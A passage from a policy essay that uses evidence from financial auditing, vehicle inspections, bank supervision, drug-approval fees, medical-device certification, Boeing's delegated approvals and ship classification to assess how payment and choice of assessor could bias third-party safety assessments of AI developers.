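Enron's fees were less than 2% of Andersen's American revenue. DeAngelo's theory predicts that a firm would not risk so many other clients to keep one. But David Duncan, the partner who ran the Enron audit, depended on Enron much more than the firm did. Andersen's earlier punishment had also been mild. In June 2001 it paid the SEC $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, another client with false accounts. That amount equaled about seven weeks of Enron's fees.

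We cannot tell from the collapse which of the fees mattered, or whether Andersen would have been stricter if someone else had appointed it. Enron's managers also hid information from their auditors, and a deceived auditor can miss problems without being lenient. Andersen does not seem to have been unusually bad, either. Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey (2004) compared large clients of the biggest accounting firms and found that Andersen's clients had not corrected their published accounts significantly more often than the other firms' clients. Either Enron was exceptional or the other big firms had similar weaknesses.

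The Enron case is also evidence against relying on rivals to expose bad work, which Hadfield and Clark's proposal partly does. Before 2002, the big accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in late 2001 and gave it a clean report, which came out a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but managers can no longer hire them. A committee of the company's board must appoint the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. Committee members cannot be managers, and the company may pay them only for serving as directors.

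This moves selection closer to the shareholders, who lose money when accounts are false. It seems to have helped where boards had already tried it. Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal (2003) studied companies that had received their first warning from an auditor that they might not survive. Those with more independent audit committees were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards. In the earlier calculation, an independent committee reduces the amount an assessor expects to lose by issuing a bad report.

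Managers have still kept some influence. Matthew Beck and Elaine Mauldin (2014) found that during the recession after 2008, audit fees fell more at companies with a powerful chief financial officer and less at companies with a powerful audit committee.

An AI developer could also have a board committee hire its assessor, but the committee would be protecting shareholders. Shareholders may gain from an early launch, while most victims of a dangerous model may be outsiders, so a committee that served shareholders loyally could prefer a lenient safety assessor.

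The act also bars auditors from selling most consulting to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and valuing assets. They can still sell tax advice if the company's audit committee approves. Much of what Andersen sold Enron would now be illegal. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, although the firm can stay indefinitely. A firm also cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

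### A levy that pays the inspector

Sarbanes-Oxley also replaced audit firms' reviews of one another with an outside inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB describes itself as a nonprofit corporation that Congress set up to protect investors (PCAOB, 2025). It registers auditors, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes firms that break the rules. The SEC appoints its board and approves its budget.

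Every year, the PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. It publishes a report on each inspection but keeps criticisms of the firm's quality control system secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

A compulsory levy on public companies and stockbroking firms funds most of the PCAOB's budget. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*, public companies owe $280.3 million of the levy for 2026 and stockbroking firms owe $25.7 million. Each company's share depends mainly on its market value. A company with 1% of the total market value would owe about $2.8 million, regardless of how the inspectors judged its auditor.

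A company cannot withhold the levy or pay it to a different inspector, so the levy gives it no power over the PCAOB. The PCAOB also mainly inspects auditors, not the companies that pay the levy. If an AI developer paid a fee to the assessor it chose and a levy to fund inspections of that assessor, only the fee would give it leverage.

But the levy does not pay for the audits themselves, so auditors still depend on their clients for fees. The American system leaves the original conflict of interest in place and funds an independent body to look for its effects.

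### Do consulting fees make auditors lenient?

Since early 2001, American companies have had to publish what they pay their auditors for audits and for other work. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson used about 3,000 of the first disclosures to look for signs that managers had adjusted their profits (*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*).

One sign was a profit that only just met or beat stock analysts' forecasts. Another was the size of a company's "discretionary accruals". Accruals are income and costs that a company records before cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be from its sales and equipment, and treat any difference between the actual and estimated amounts as the result of managers' choices.

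Companies that bought more consulting from their auditor were more likely to just meet or beat forecasts, and they had larger discretionary accruals. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed fewer of these signs of earnings management, perhaps because the fees paid for more work. So if anything corrupted the audits, it doesn't seem to have been fees as such. The working paper *The Relation Between Auditor's Fees* (Johnson, Nelson and Frankel, 2002) also reports no relation between buying consulting and meeting other profit targets.

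Share prices tended to do worse on the day companies disclosed unexpectedly high consulting fees. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that the researchers considered this "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for a riskier audit.

Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) studied fees from the same year and came to the opposite conclusion. They examined which of more than 1,000 companies in financial trouble received a going-concern opinion, the auditor's warning that a company may not survive the next year. Clients dislike these warnings because they can frighten off lenders, so an auditor that wanted to please a client would avoid giving one. Auditors were no less likely to give the warning to companies that paid them more, whether for consulting or for the audit. DeFond and colleagues think auditors'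 fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation outweighed the fees.

Both results could be correct because they concern different decisions. If a company collapses soon after a clean opinion, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell when an auditor has accepted a slightly optimistic estimate of unpaid bills. An auditor with something to gain would therefore be lenient about such estimates and strict about issuing warnings, just as rating agencies did larger favours on complicated deals.

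But the evidence for hidden leniency is fragile. Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003) repeated the accruals test, adjusting for each company's performance, and the link with consulting largely disappeared. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) used corrections to published accounts, which are harder to dispute than estimated accruals. They found no consistent relation between corrections and payments for computer systems, a kind of consulting that Sarbanes-Oxley had banned. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditor made fewer corrections, while those that bought more miscellaneous services made more.

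### Are large clients treated gently?

Shortly before Enron's collapse, J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis published a study testing whether auditors are more lenient with large clients. They measured each client's importance to the local office that audited it, because an office may depend on a client that hardly matters to the whole firm, as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron.

Offices of the five biggest audit firms treated their larger clients more strictly. These clients had smaller discretionary accruals, and the offices were more likely to issue going-concern warnings to those in financial trouble. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow when a large company fails.

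The study's reassuring result applies to the average large client in a market where investors sue auditors. It applies less to AI assessors, which few people outside the industry could sue. It also doesn't rule out a few serious exceptions, and Enron may have been one.

### Why fee studies can miss bias

Clients and auditors choose each other, and each knows things that researchers don't. A fast-growing company may buy a lot of consulting and also have unusual accruals, so the two would be linked even if its auditor wasn't lenient. And if consulting does make auditors lenient but they sell it mostly to sound companies they know well, the two effects could cancel out and researchers would find no link.

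A more basic problem is that nearly every company in these studies chose its own auditor. If being chosen by the client makes all auditors somewhat lenient, comparing those paid large fees with those paid small ones will not reveal it. In Gujarat, by contrast, researchers could see what happened when the same audit firms no longer needed the plant's approval.

Clive Lennox (2000) came closer to testing the effect of choice. He used British companies' records to estimate which audit opinion each would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. Companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision, so they seem to have had some success in shopping for opinions. His method is much weaker than random assignment because it relies on estimates of opinions that no auditor issued.

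### When an auditor cannot be reappointed

Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms after nine years. For many years the limit was three terms of three years each. The client paid the auditor throughout, but the auditor could hope for reappointment only during its first two terms. In the third, it knew it would have to leave regardless of what it reported.

Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta (2016) found that auditors became more conservative in the third term, allowing less optimism in companies' accounts. This is some of the best evidence from auditing that the hope of being rehired matters separately from the fee. But auditors could also have become more conservative because they knew the company better after six years, or because a successor would soon review their work.

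Rotation also has drawbacks. In another study of Italy, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that audits were worse in the first three years after a company changed auditors than in later years. New auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged about 16% less, presumably to win the client, and later raised their fees.

Until 1995, Spain had a rule requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but it repealed the rule before any company had to do so. Emiliano Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues (2009) found no sign that auditors were more willing to give going-concern warnings while the rule was in force. The European Union nevertheless adopted rotation in 2014 for all its listed companies, banks and insurers, normally requiring a new auditor after ten years.

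The Italian results suggest giving an AI assessor one long term that the developer cannot renew. The assessor would have time to learn how the developer works, and less reason to favor the developer in the hope of being reappointed. If few assessors are qualified, however, it might still expect the developer to hire it again after its successor's term.

### What happens when inspectors arrive

Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied the effect of the PCAOB using foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. The law requires the PCAOB to inspect their auditors, but for years China and several European countries refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux could therefore compare companies that were under the same American rules but differed in whether their auditors faced inspection.

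Auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of adjusted profits. Inspection may not explain the whole difference, because countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, such as how strictly they enforced their own laws.

Companies in both groups chose and paid their auditors, so the finding supports Hadfield and Clark's central claim that government can improve the work of client-paid assessors by checking it.

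In 2022, China let in inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. They found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits they reviewed at KPMG's mainland China firm and in three of the four they reviewed at PwC's Hong Kong firm. Eight audits are too few to show how common bad work was, but both firms belonged to famous networks, and having a reputation to protect did not prevent these deficiencies.

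Inspection can also push out weak assessors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small American audit firms stopped auditing public companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. The firms that left tended to do lower-quality work than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a going-concern warning from the next auditor.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts themselves may still be correct. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a correction of the accounts. The deficiency rates also aren't representative of all audits, because inspectors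 mostly pick audits they consider risky.

The rates below for the largest firms come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The figures for all firms come from *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Thomson Reuters) and *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

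| Audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

Some kinds of audits still have high deficiency rates. In 2025 inspectors found deficiencies in 58% of audits by foreign firms outside the global networks. They also found deficiencies in 66% of the stockbroking-firm audits they inspected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

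The improvement coincided with a political attack on the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, was forced out that July. The SEC later replaced most of the board and chose Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, as chair (JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*).

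George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved that much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the fall from 20% to 8% was due to chance alone. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, first before the board and then before the SEC. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, though he admits he is speculating about a secret process. EY, which had the largest fall, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

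Kramer's calculation shows that something changed, but doesn't identify the cause. Preliminary results had already shown an improvement in 2025, before the new board took office, so later interference is unlikely to explain all of it. Favours to the Big Four would not explain it either, because the rate at annually inspected American firms outside the global networks fell even further, from 52% to 18%, according to Jha. But the rate at the global networks' foreign firms rose slightly, and the international body of audit regulators found more problems in its own 2025 survey (Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*). More lenient inspections would produce the same American figures as better audits, and outsiders can't see the draft reports that would show which happened.

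The PCAOB took 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The drop in fines overstates the decline in enforcement because a single $25 million penalty against KPMG's Dutch firm made up most of the 2024 total.

The PCAOB's budget also fell 9.4% to $362.1 million for 2026, and its levy on companies fell 18.4% (Ho 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The PCAOB has approved a further cut to $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). SEC chair Paul Atkins defends close control of the budget by arguing that the levy "functions as a tax" on companies (quoted in King & Spalding 2026, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*).

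In August 2026 the PCAOB said it would close its internal office that represents investors' interests (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would make the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

The levy has therefore stopped audit clients, but not politicians, from cutting the inspector's funding. It also doesn't stop the inspected firms from hiring the inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG recruited PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating by its staff on training exams.

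### What AI assessment lacks

Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that have developed over decades, so an inspector can often show that an auditor skipped a required step. Brundage and colleagues find that standards for outside AI assessment are only starting to appear. They propose four levels of assurance to show readers how much an audit can establish. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

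Auditors also have many more clients than AI assessors do. European Union rules treat a client as a possible threat to independence if it provides more than 15% of an auditor's fees for three years in a row. An AI assessor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each, which is above that threshold.

The liability of AI assessors is mostly untested. Investors misled by false accounts can use the fall in the share price to show how much they lost, and securities law specifies whom they can sue. Someone harmed by an AI system would have to show that the assessor owed them a duty of care and that a better assessment would have prevented the harm.

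Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke an assessor's accreditation and with the government having the final say on its standards. They don't think such an inspector would solve the payment problem, and they call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

The PCAOB reviewed parts of 780 audits in 2025, only a sample of the total. Because there are few frontier developers, an inspector of AI assessors could re-examine every frontier assessment each year with a much smaller staff than the PCAOB's, so a lenient assessor could not count on escaping review. But the inspector would need staff who can recognise a bad assessment and enough independence to publish their findings.

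## Banks, vehicle tests, factories and medical devices

Nearly every company in the auditing studies both paid its auditor and chose it, so those studies cannot show how much of the harm comes from payment and how much from choice. In some other industries, people pay for inspections or reviews without choosing who does them. Car owners in Chile pay for their inspections even in towns with only one testing station, where they have no local alternative. American drug companies pay for reviews by an agency they cannot replace.

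| Case | Who pays? | Can the assessed party choose its assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| New York vehicle tests | The car's owner | Yes, from thousands of stations |
| Chilean town with one station | The car's owner | No, unless the owner drives to another town |
| Chilean town with several stations | The car's owner | Yes |
| Factory audits for big brands | The factory or the brand | Sometimes |
| US banks | The bank, in most cases | Yes, by changing its charter |
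| US drug approval | The drug company | No |
| Medical devices in Europe | The manufacturer | Yes |
| Boeing's delegated approvals | Boeing, as employer | The assessors are its own staff |
| Ship classification | The shipowner | Yes |

### Emissions tests in New York

Private garages, car dealers and petrol stations test cars' emissions in New York State. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a station cannot win customers by charging less, but it can hope for their repair work, which may be worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year.

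They then used 28 million tests done at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010 to see whether stations with more competitors passed more cars. The pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional station within 0.2 miles, or about 0.09 points higher after adjusting for differences in the cars and the area. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, this is roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should have failed.

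Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby, which suggests that pass rates rose elsewhere because of competition, not because stations in crowded areas see different cars. The effect was also stronger for older cars, whose computers a mechanic could more easily reset to hide a fault. Newly opened stations responded most to competition, which is a bad sign for AI, where nearly all the assessors would be new.

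Fixing the price of vehicle tests did not prevent leniency, which was one of the few ways stations could still compete for customers. A standard fee for AI assessments would create the same incentive if developers could still choose their assessors.

The effect of one car in 100 measures only what one more competitor adds, not the total amount of fraud. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that stations fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

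### When a second station opens in Chile

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied what happens when a second firm starts testing vehicles in areas of Chile that had only one. The government decides how many firms can test vehicles in each area and auctions the right to do so, usually for ten years. Stations may not repair cars, sell parts or advertise, and they charge the price they bid in the auction. Drivers pay for the test whether there is one firm or two, so a second firm gives them a choice without changing who pays.

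Between 2015 and 2024 the government allowed more inspection firms into 13 markets outside Santiago. Barahona and colleagues used more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old, and compared results for the same vehicle at the same station before and after a competitor arrived. The chance of passing rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part of the test rose from about 90% to 95%, so stations rejected about half as many cars for emissions. The rise began about six months before the new station opened, perhaps because the existing station wanted to become known for easy passes before its competitor arrived.

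Pass rates rose most when a town went from one firm to two, and further competitors made little difference. This may explain the small effect in New York, where most stations already had many competitors.

Air monitors in towns with a new competitor recorded about 20% more fine-particle pollution, which suggests that the stations were passing dirty cars and not just being less strict with clean ones. Traffic accidents did not increase, possibly because drivers notice bad brakes and fix them anyway. The study's main weakness is that only 13 markets changed, mostly because the number of vehicles there was growing. The estimates are also smaller and less certain without an adjustment for each station's own trend.

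Chile's experience casts doubt on Hadfield and Clark's proposal, which relies on government to keep competing regulators honest. Chilean officials make frequent unannounced visits to stations, and the ministry rotates them to keep them from becoming friendly with the staff. By 2015 most stations were sending their results to the ministry electronically. In ten years the ministry ended three concessions because the firms had issued certificates without inspecting the vehicles. Stations still became lenient once they had a competitor, and an AI developer's threat to switch regulators would matter far more than one driver's threat to switch stations. Barahona and colleagues suggest that enforcement works less well when every firm behaves the same way, because none of them stands out. They recommend giving each area to a single firm, as Ireland, Portugal and Spain do, and having firms compete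 in the auction instead of for drivers.

### Audits of suppliers' factories

Many brands have auditors check working conditions at the factories that supply them. The brand or the factory may pay for the audit. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) used records of nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers to study what affects the number of violations auditors report.

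The three researchers found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. Auditors also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the factory before, when the team's members had less training or experience, and when they were all men. The audits all concerned codes of conduct, so an auditor's judgement could matter more than in a vehicle test.

The link with payment is weaker evidence than the results from Chile, because nobody decided at random which factories would pay. Factories that pay for their own audits might have better conditions, or they might have more say in who does the audit. In the second case, some of the apparent effect of payment would come from the factory's influence over the choice of auditor.

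Short and Toffel later reviewed research on many kinds of outside monitor. According to Harvard Business School, they concluded that monitors tend to be more lenient when the monitored firm pays them directly, and also when they face more competition, have a long relationship with the firm, can sell it other services, or lack training. A law could address the sale of other services and the lack of training without changing who pays.

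### Banks that change their regulator

Banks in the United States can change their regulator by changing their charter, which is their licence to operate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, supervises banks with national charters. State banking departments share supervision of state-chartered banks with either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC and most state departments charge the banks they supervise, so they lose income when a bank leaves.

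Supervisors rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in urgent trouble). Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found that changing charter often brought a better rating. Among national banks with a rating of 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with two thirds of those that switched. Among state banks, the figures were a third for those that kept their charter and half for those that switched.

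Regulators are supposed to turn away troubled banks, so the banks that managed to switch may already have been improving. To account for this, Rezende used only the fee differences that depend on a bank's size. New York's fee, for example, jumps when a bank's assets reach $50 million, which gives a bank just above that line an extra reason to leave, whatever its financial health. Rezende estimated that switching raised a bank's chance of a rating of 1 or 2 to almost 100%. This estimate applies to banks that would switch because of fees, and most of those banks are small.

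Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating. If the new regulators had only been correcting harsh ratings, the two groups should have failed at the same rate. Colonial Bank left the OCC for a state charter in 2008, when the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, and failed in 2009.

These regulators are public agencies with no shareholders, but wanting to keep banks and the fees they pay seems to have been enough to make the agencies generous to newcomers. Requiring AI assessors to be nonprofits would therefore not remove the temptation to be generous to the companies that pay them.

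The regulators compete on price too. In American Banker's *OCC's Hsu makes big cuts to bank assessment fees*, the OCC's acting head, Michael Hsu, said he was cutting fees to close the gap with what state banks pay. It was the OCC's fourth cut in four years. Hadfield and Clark want competition to lower the cost of regulation, as it did here, but a regulator that keeps cutting its fees risks having less to spend on examiners.

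### State and federal examiners at the same bank

State-chartered banks also let us compare supervisors that charge banks with supervisors that don't. The states charge for supervision, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for examinations. Since the 1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining most of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. A bank can't choose which supervisor examines it next, so healthier banks can't favor one supervisor over the other.

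Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal supervisors were much stricter than state supervisors with the same banks. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and state supervisors 38%. State supervisors were also more likely to raise a rating, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of a bank's management, which depend most on judgement.

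State leniency seems to have done harm. A bank was 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later when the gap between its past federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. States with wider gaps also had more bank failures.

Fees can explain only part of this gap, and the study does not show exactly how much. Agarwal and colleagues did not know what each bank paid, so they used its size as a proxy, because state fees rise with a bank's assets. State supervisors were about 30% more lenient with larger banks, relative to federal supervisors. Even that extra leniency may not come from fees, since a state has other reasons to protect a large bank, such as the jobs it provides. But the size comparison would also miss any leniency that fees cause equally at large and small banks.

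The local economy affected state supervisors' leniency more than bank size did. They were about 50% more lenient when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, probably because they did not want to close banks or restrict lending in bad times. An AI assessor answerable to a state that depends on AI jobs could face similar pressure even if developers paid it nothing.

States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were less lenient. So the amount of funding a supervisor has may matter as well as its source. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of a job. Supervisors were stricter in states where more examiners went on to work in finance, perhaps because those states had more capable staff.

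In *Bank Supervision*, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) reviewed this and other research and concluded that capture might not play a large role in bank supervision in the United States and Europe. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks. Their conclusion fits Rezende's results more easily if the problem comes less from examiners' loyalties than from agencies' wish to keep the banks they supervise.

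### Drug companies that pay but cannot choose

In many countries, banks pay a levy to a supervisor they cannot leave. *Who pays for banking supervision*, a study of 90 supervisors, found this arrangement more often when the supervisor is a separate financial authority than when it is the central bank. The best-studied example of companies paying a regulator they cannot choose is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

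The FDA has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since 1992. Before that it depended on money from Congress, and reviews often took two years or more. The fee for a full application was about $4.3 million in 2025, and fees provide roughly two thirds of the budget for regulating human drugs. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it cannot take the application to another agency.

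In return for the fees, the FDA promises to decide on most applications by a deadline, usually ten months after it accepts the application, or six for drugs that might be a major advance. Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2005) found that approvals became much faster after the fees began, with no significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000 years from drugs that were later withdrawn.

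Other researchers found signs that the deadlines did some harm. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) reported that the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and that these drugs later had more safety problems. Their odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high as for other drugs, though this figure is very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but Carpenter and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2012 study. Mary Olson (2008) also found more serious side effects among drugs the FDA reviewed faster.

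A fully taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines would have the same problem, but the fees give the industry a say in setting them. The law that allows the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with drug companies. The current law runs until September 2027. If Congress let it lapse, the FDA could lose much of the money that pays its reviewers, so neither the agency nor Congress can easily abandon the talks.

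No single drug company can punish the FDA for rejecting its drug, but the industry as a whole influences how the FDA works. For the first ten years, for example, the FDA could not spend the industry's fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. Aaron Mitchell and colleagues (2022) concluded that the laws renewing the fees had also changed drug regulation more widely in ways that favoured the industry. Since 2007 the FDA has had to consult patient and consumer groups and publish minutes of its negotiations with the industry.

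Such negotiations could be even more lopsided in AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Even if a law made them pay for assessments by an agency they didn't choose, they might still win short deadlines or a narrow set of tests in exchange for supporting the fee. Setting the fee in permanent legislation would give them fewer chances to win such concessions.

### The PIP breast implants

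Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants for hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. Under EU law it needed a certificate from a notified body, the same kind of assessor the AI Act uses. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, which approved its quality system from 1997.

For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the silicone and the records of buying it before the inspectors arrived. French health officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

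Women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland in several countries. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a company's business records, but had to investigate if they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court left it to national law to determine whether they owed patients compensation. German courts rejected the claim behind this ruling, but in 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that notified bodies could in principle be liable to patients.

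A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and France's highest court set aside the reversal in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent. PIP had bought far too little medical gel for the number of implants it was making, which a check of its purchases could have revealed. Disputes over which women should receive compensation, and how much, continued after that ruling.

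Nothing in these rulings shows that TÜV Rheinland knew about the silicone or ignored it to keep PIP's business, although the case is often cited as an example of a paid certifier going easy on its client. TÜV Rheinland followed weak rules, and PIP deceived it. A public inspector who always announced visits could have missed the fraud too. The EU responded by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

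A test by journalists provides better evidence about the effects of choice. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with the same kind of flaw as a real one that had been withdrawn from sale. They approached several notified bodies and found one willing to approve it. A manufacturer needed approval from only one body, so a bad product could get through even if the others were strict.

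### Boeing's own employees

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor set off new flight-control software, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees.

About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit, while the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50. In 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees with delegated powers. Of those who responded, 39% said they had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it, according to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives.

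Boeing's own engineers, rather than a hired outside firm, helped assess the 737 MAX, which critics of private regulation often cite. An engineer who angers Boeing may lose a salary, a promotion and the good opinion of colleagues, whereas an outside firm may lose one client out of many. The engineer has also spent years working towards the company's goals and may sincerely share its view of what is safe. The case is therefore much better evidence against letting AI developers assess themselves than against having them hire outside assessors. BSA proposed self-assessment in place of California's outside assessors.

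Two Boeing pilots also deceived the FAA about the new software, as the company admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department. Any assessor that relied on what those pilots said might have made mistakes, however it was paid.

The Boeing case is relevant to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, in which a small number of officials would oversee the private regulators. The FAA had the authority to take work back from Boeing's unit, but it had too few staff to know when it should do so.

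### Paid certification that seems to work

The PIP and 737 MAX cases became famous because they ended badly. Correct certificates don't lead to inquiries, so a list of scandals cannot show how often paid assessors fail. Some industries have relied on paid assessors for more than a century.

Most large merchant ships carry a certificate from a classification society, a private organisation that sets standards for hulls and machinery and inspects ships against them. The first, now called Lloyd's Register, began in London in 1760 to serve insurers who wanted to know which ships were sound. Today the shipowner chooses and pays the society.

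Several other parties check the results. Insurers lose money when a ship sinks, so they generally want ships certified by one of the leading societies. Port officials inspect visiting ships and can detain dangerous ones. The European and North Atlantic countries that share these inspections publish how often each society was responsible for the faults. For the leading societies, this is well below 1% of inspections. Courts can also punish a careless society. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts convicted the Italian society that had certified it.

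The leading societies have also agreed on rules to stop owners from switching societies to escape a strict inspector. A society taking on a ship must get its records from the previous society, and the owner must deal with any overdue repairs. Clark and Hadfield want AI regulators to hand over a client's test results so that the client can switch more easily. In shipping, transferring records makes switching less useful to an owner with something to hide. An AI law could do the same by requiring the new assessor to follow up every problem the old one found.

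Manufacturers also pay laboratories to test electrical goods. Underwriters Laboratories, the best-known American one, started in 1894 with support from fire insurers. It tests a sample of the product, then visits the factory unannounced to check whether the manufacturer has changed anything. A survey by the testing industry's trade association found dangerous faults in about 17% of products that manufacturers had certified themselves, and in fewer than 1% of those certified by a laboratory. The association's members sell these tests, and careful manufacturers may be more likely to buy them, so the benefit of testing is probably smaller than the survey suggests.

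Neither industry has run an experiment like the one in Gujarat, so their records can't prove that payment by the client does no harm. The records suggest that the effects can be small when faults show up quickly and someone with money at stake is looking for them. A toaster that catches fire or a ship that leaks is a fairly clear sign that its certificate was wrong. Laboratories and classification societies also have thousands of clients, so losing one usually does them little harm. Port inspections have no close equivalent in AI, and few insurers yet stand to lose much if an AI assessor is wrong.

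## Other ways to pay, tested against the evidence

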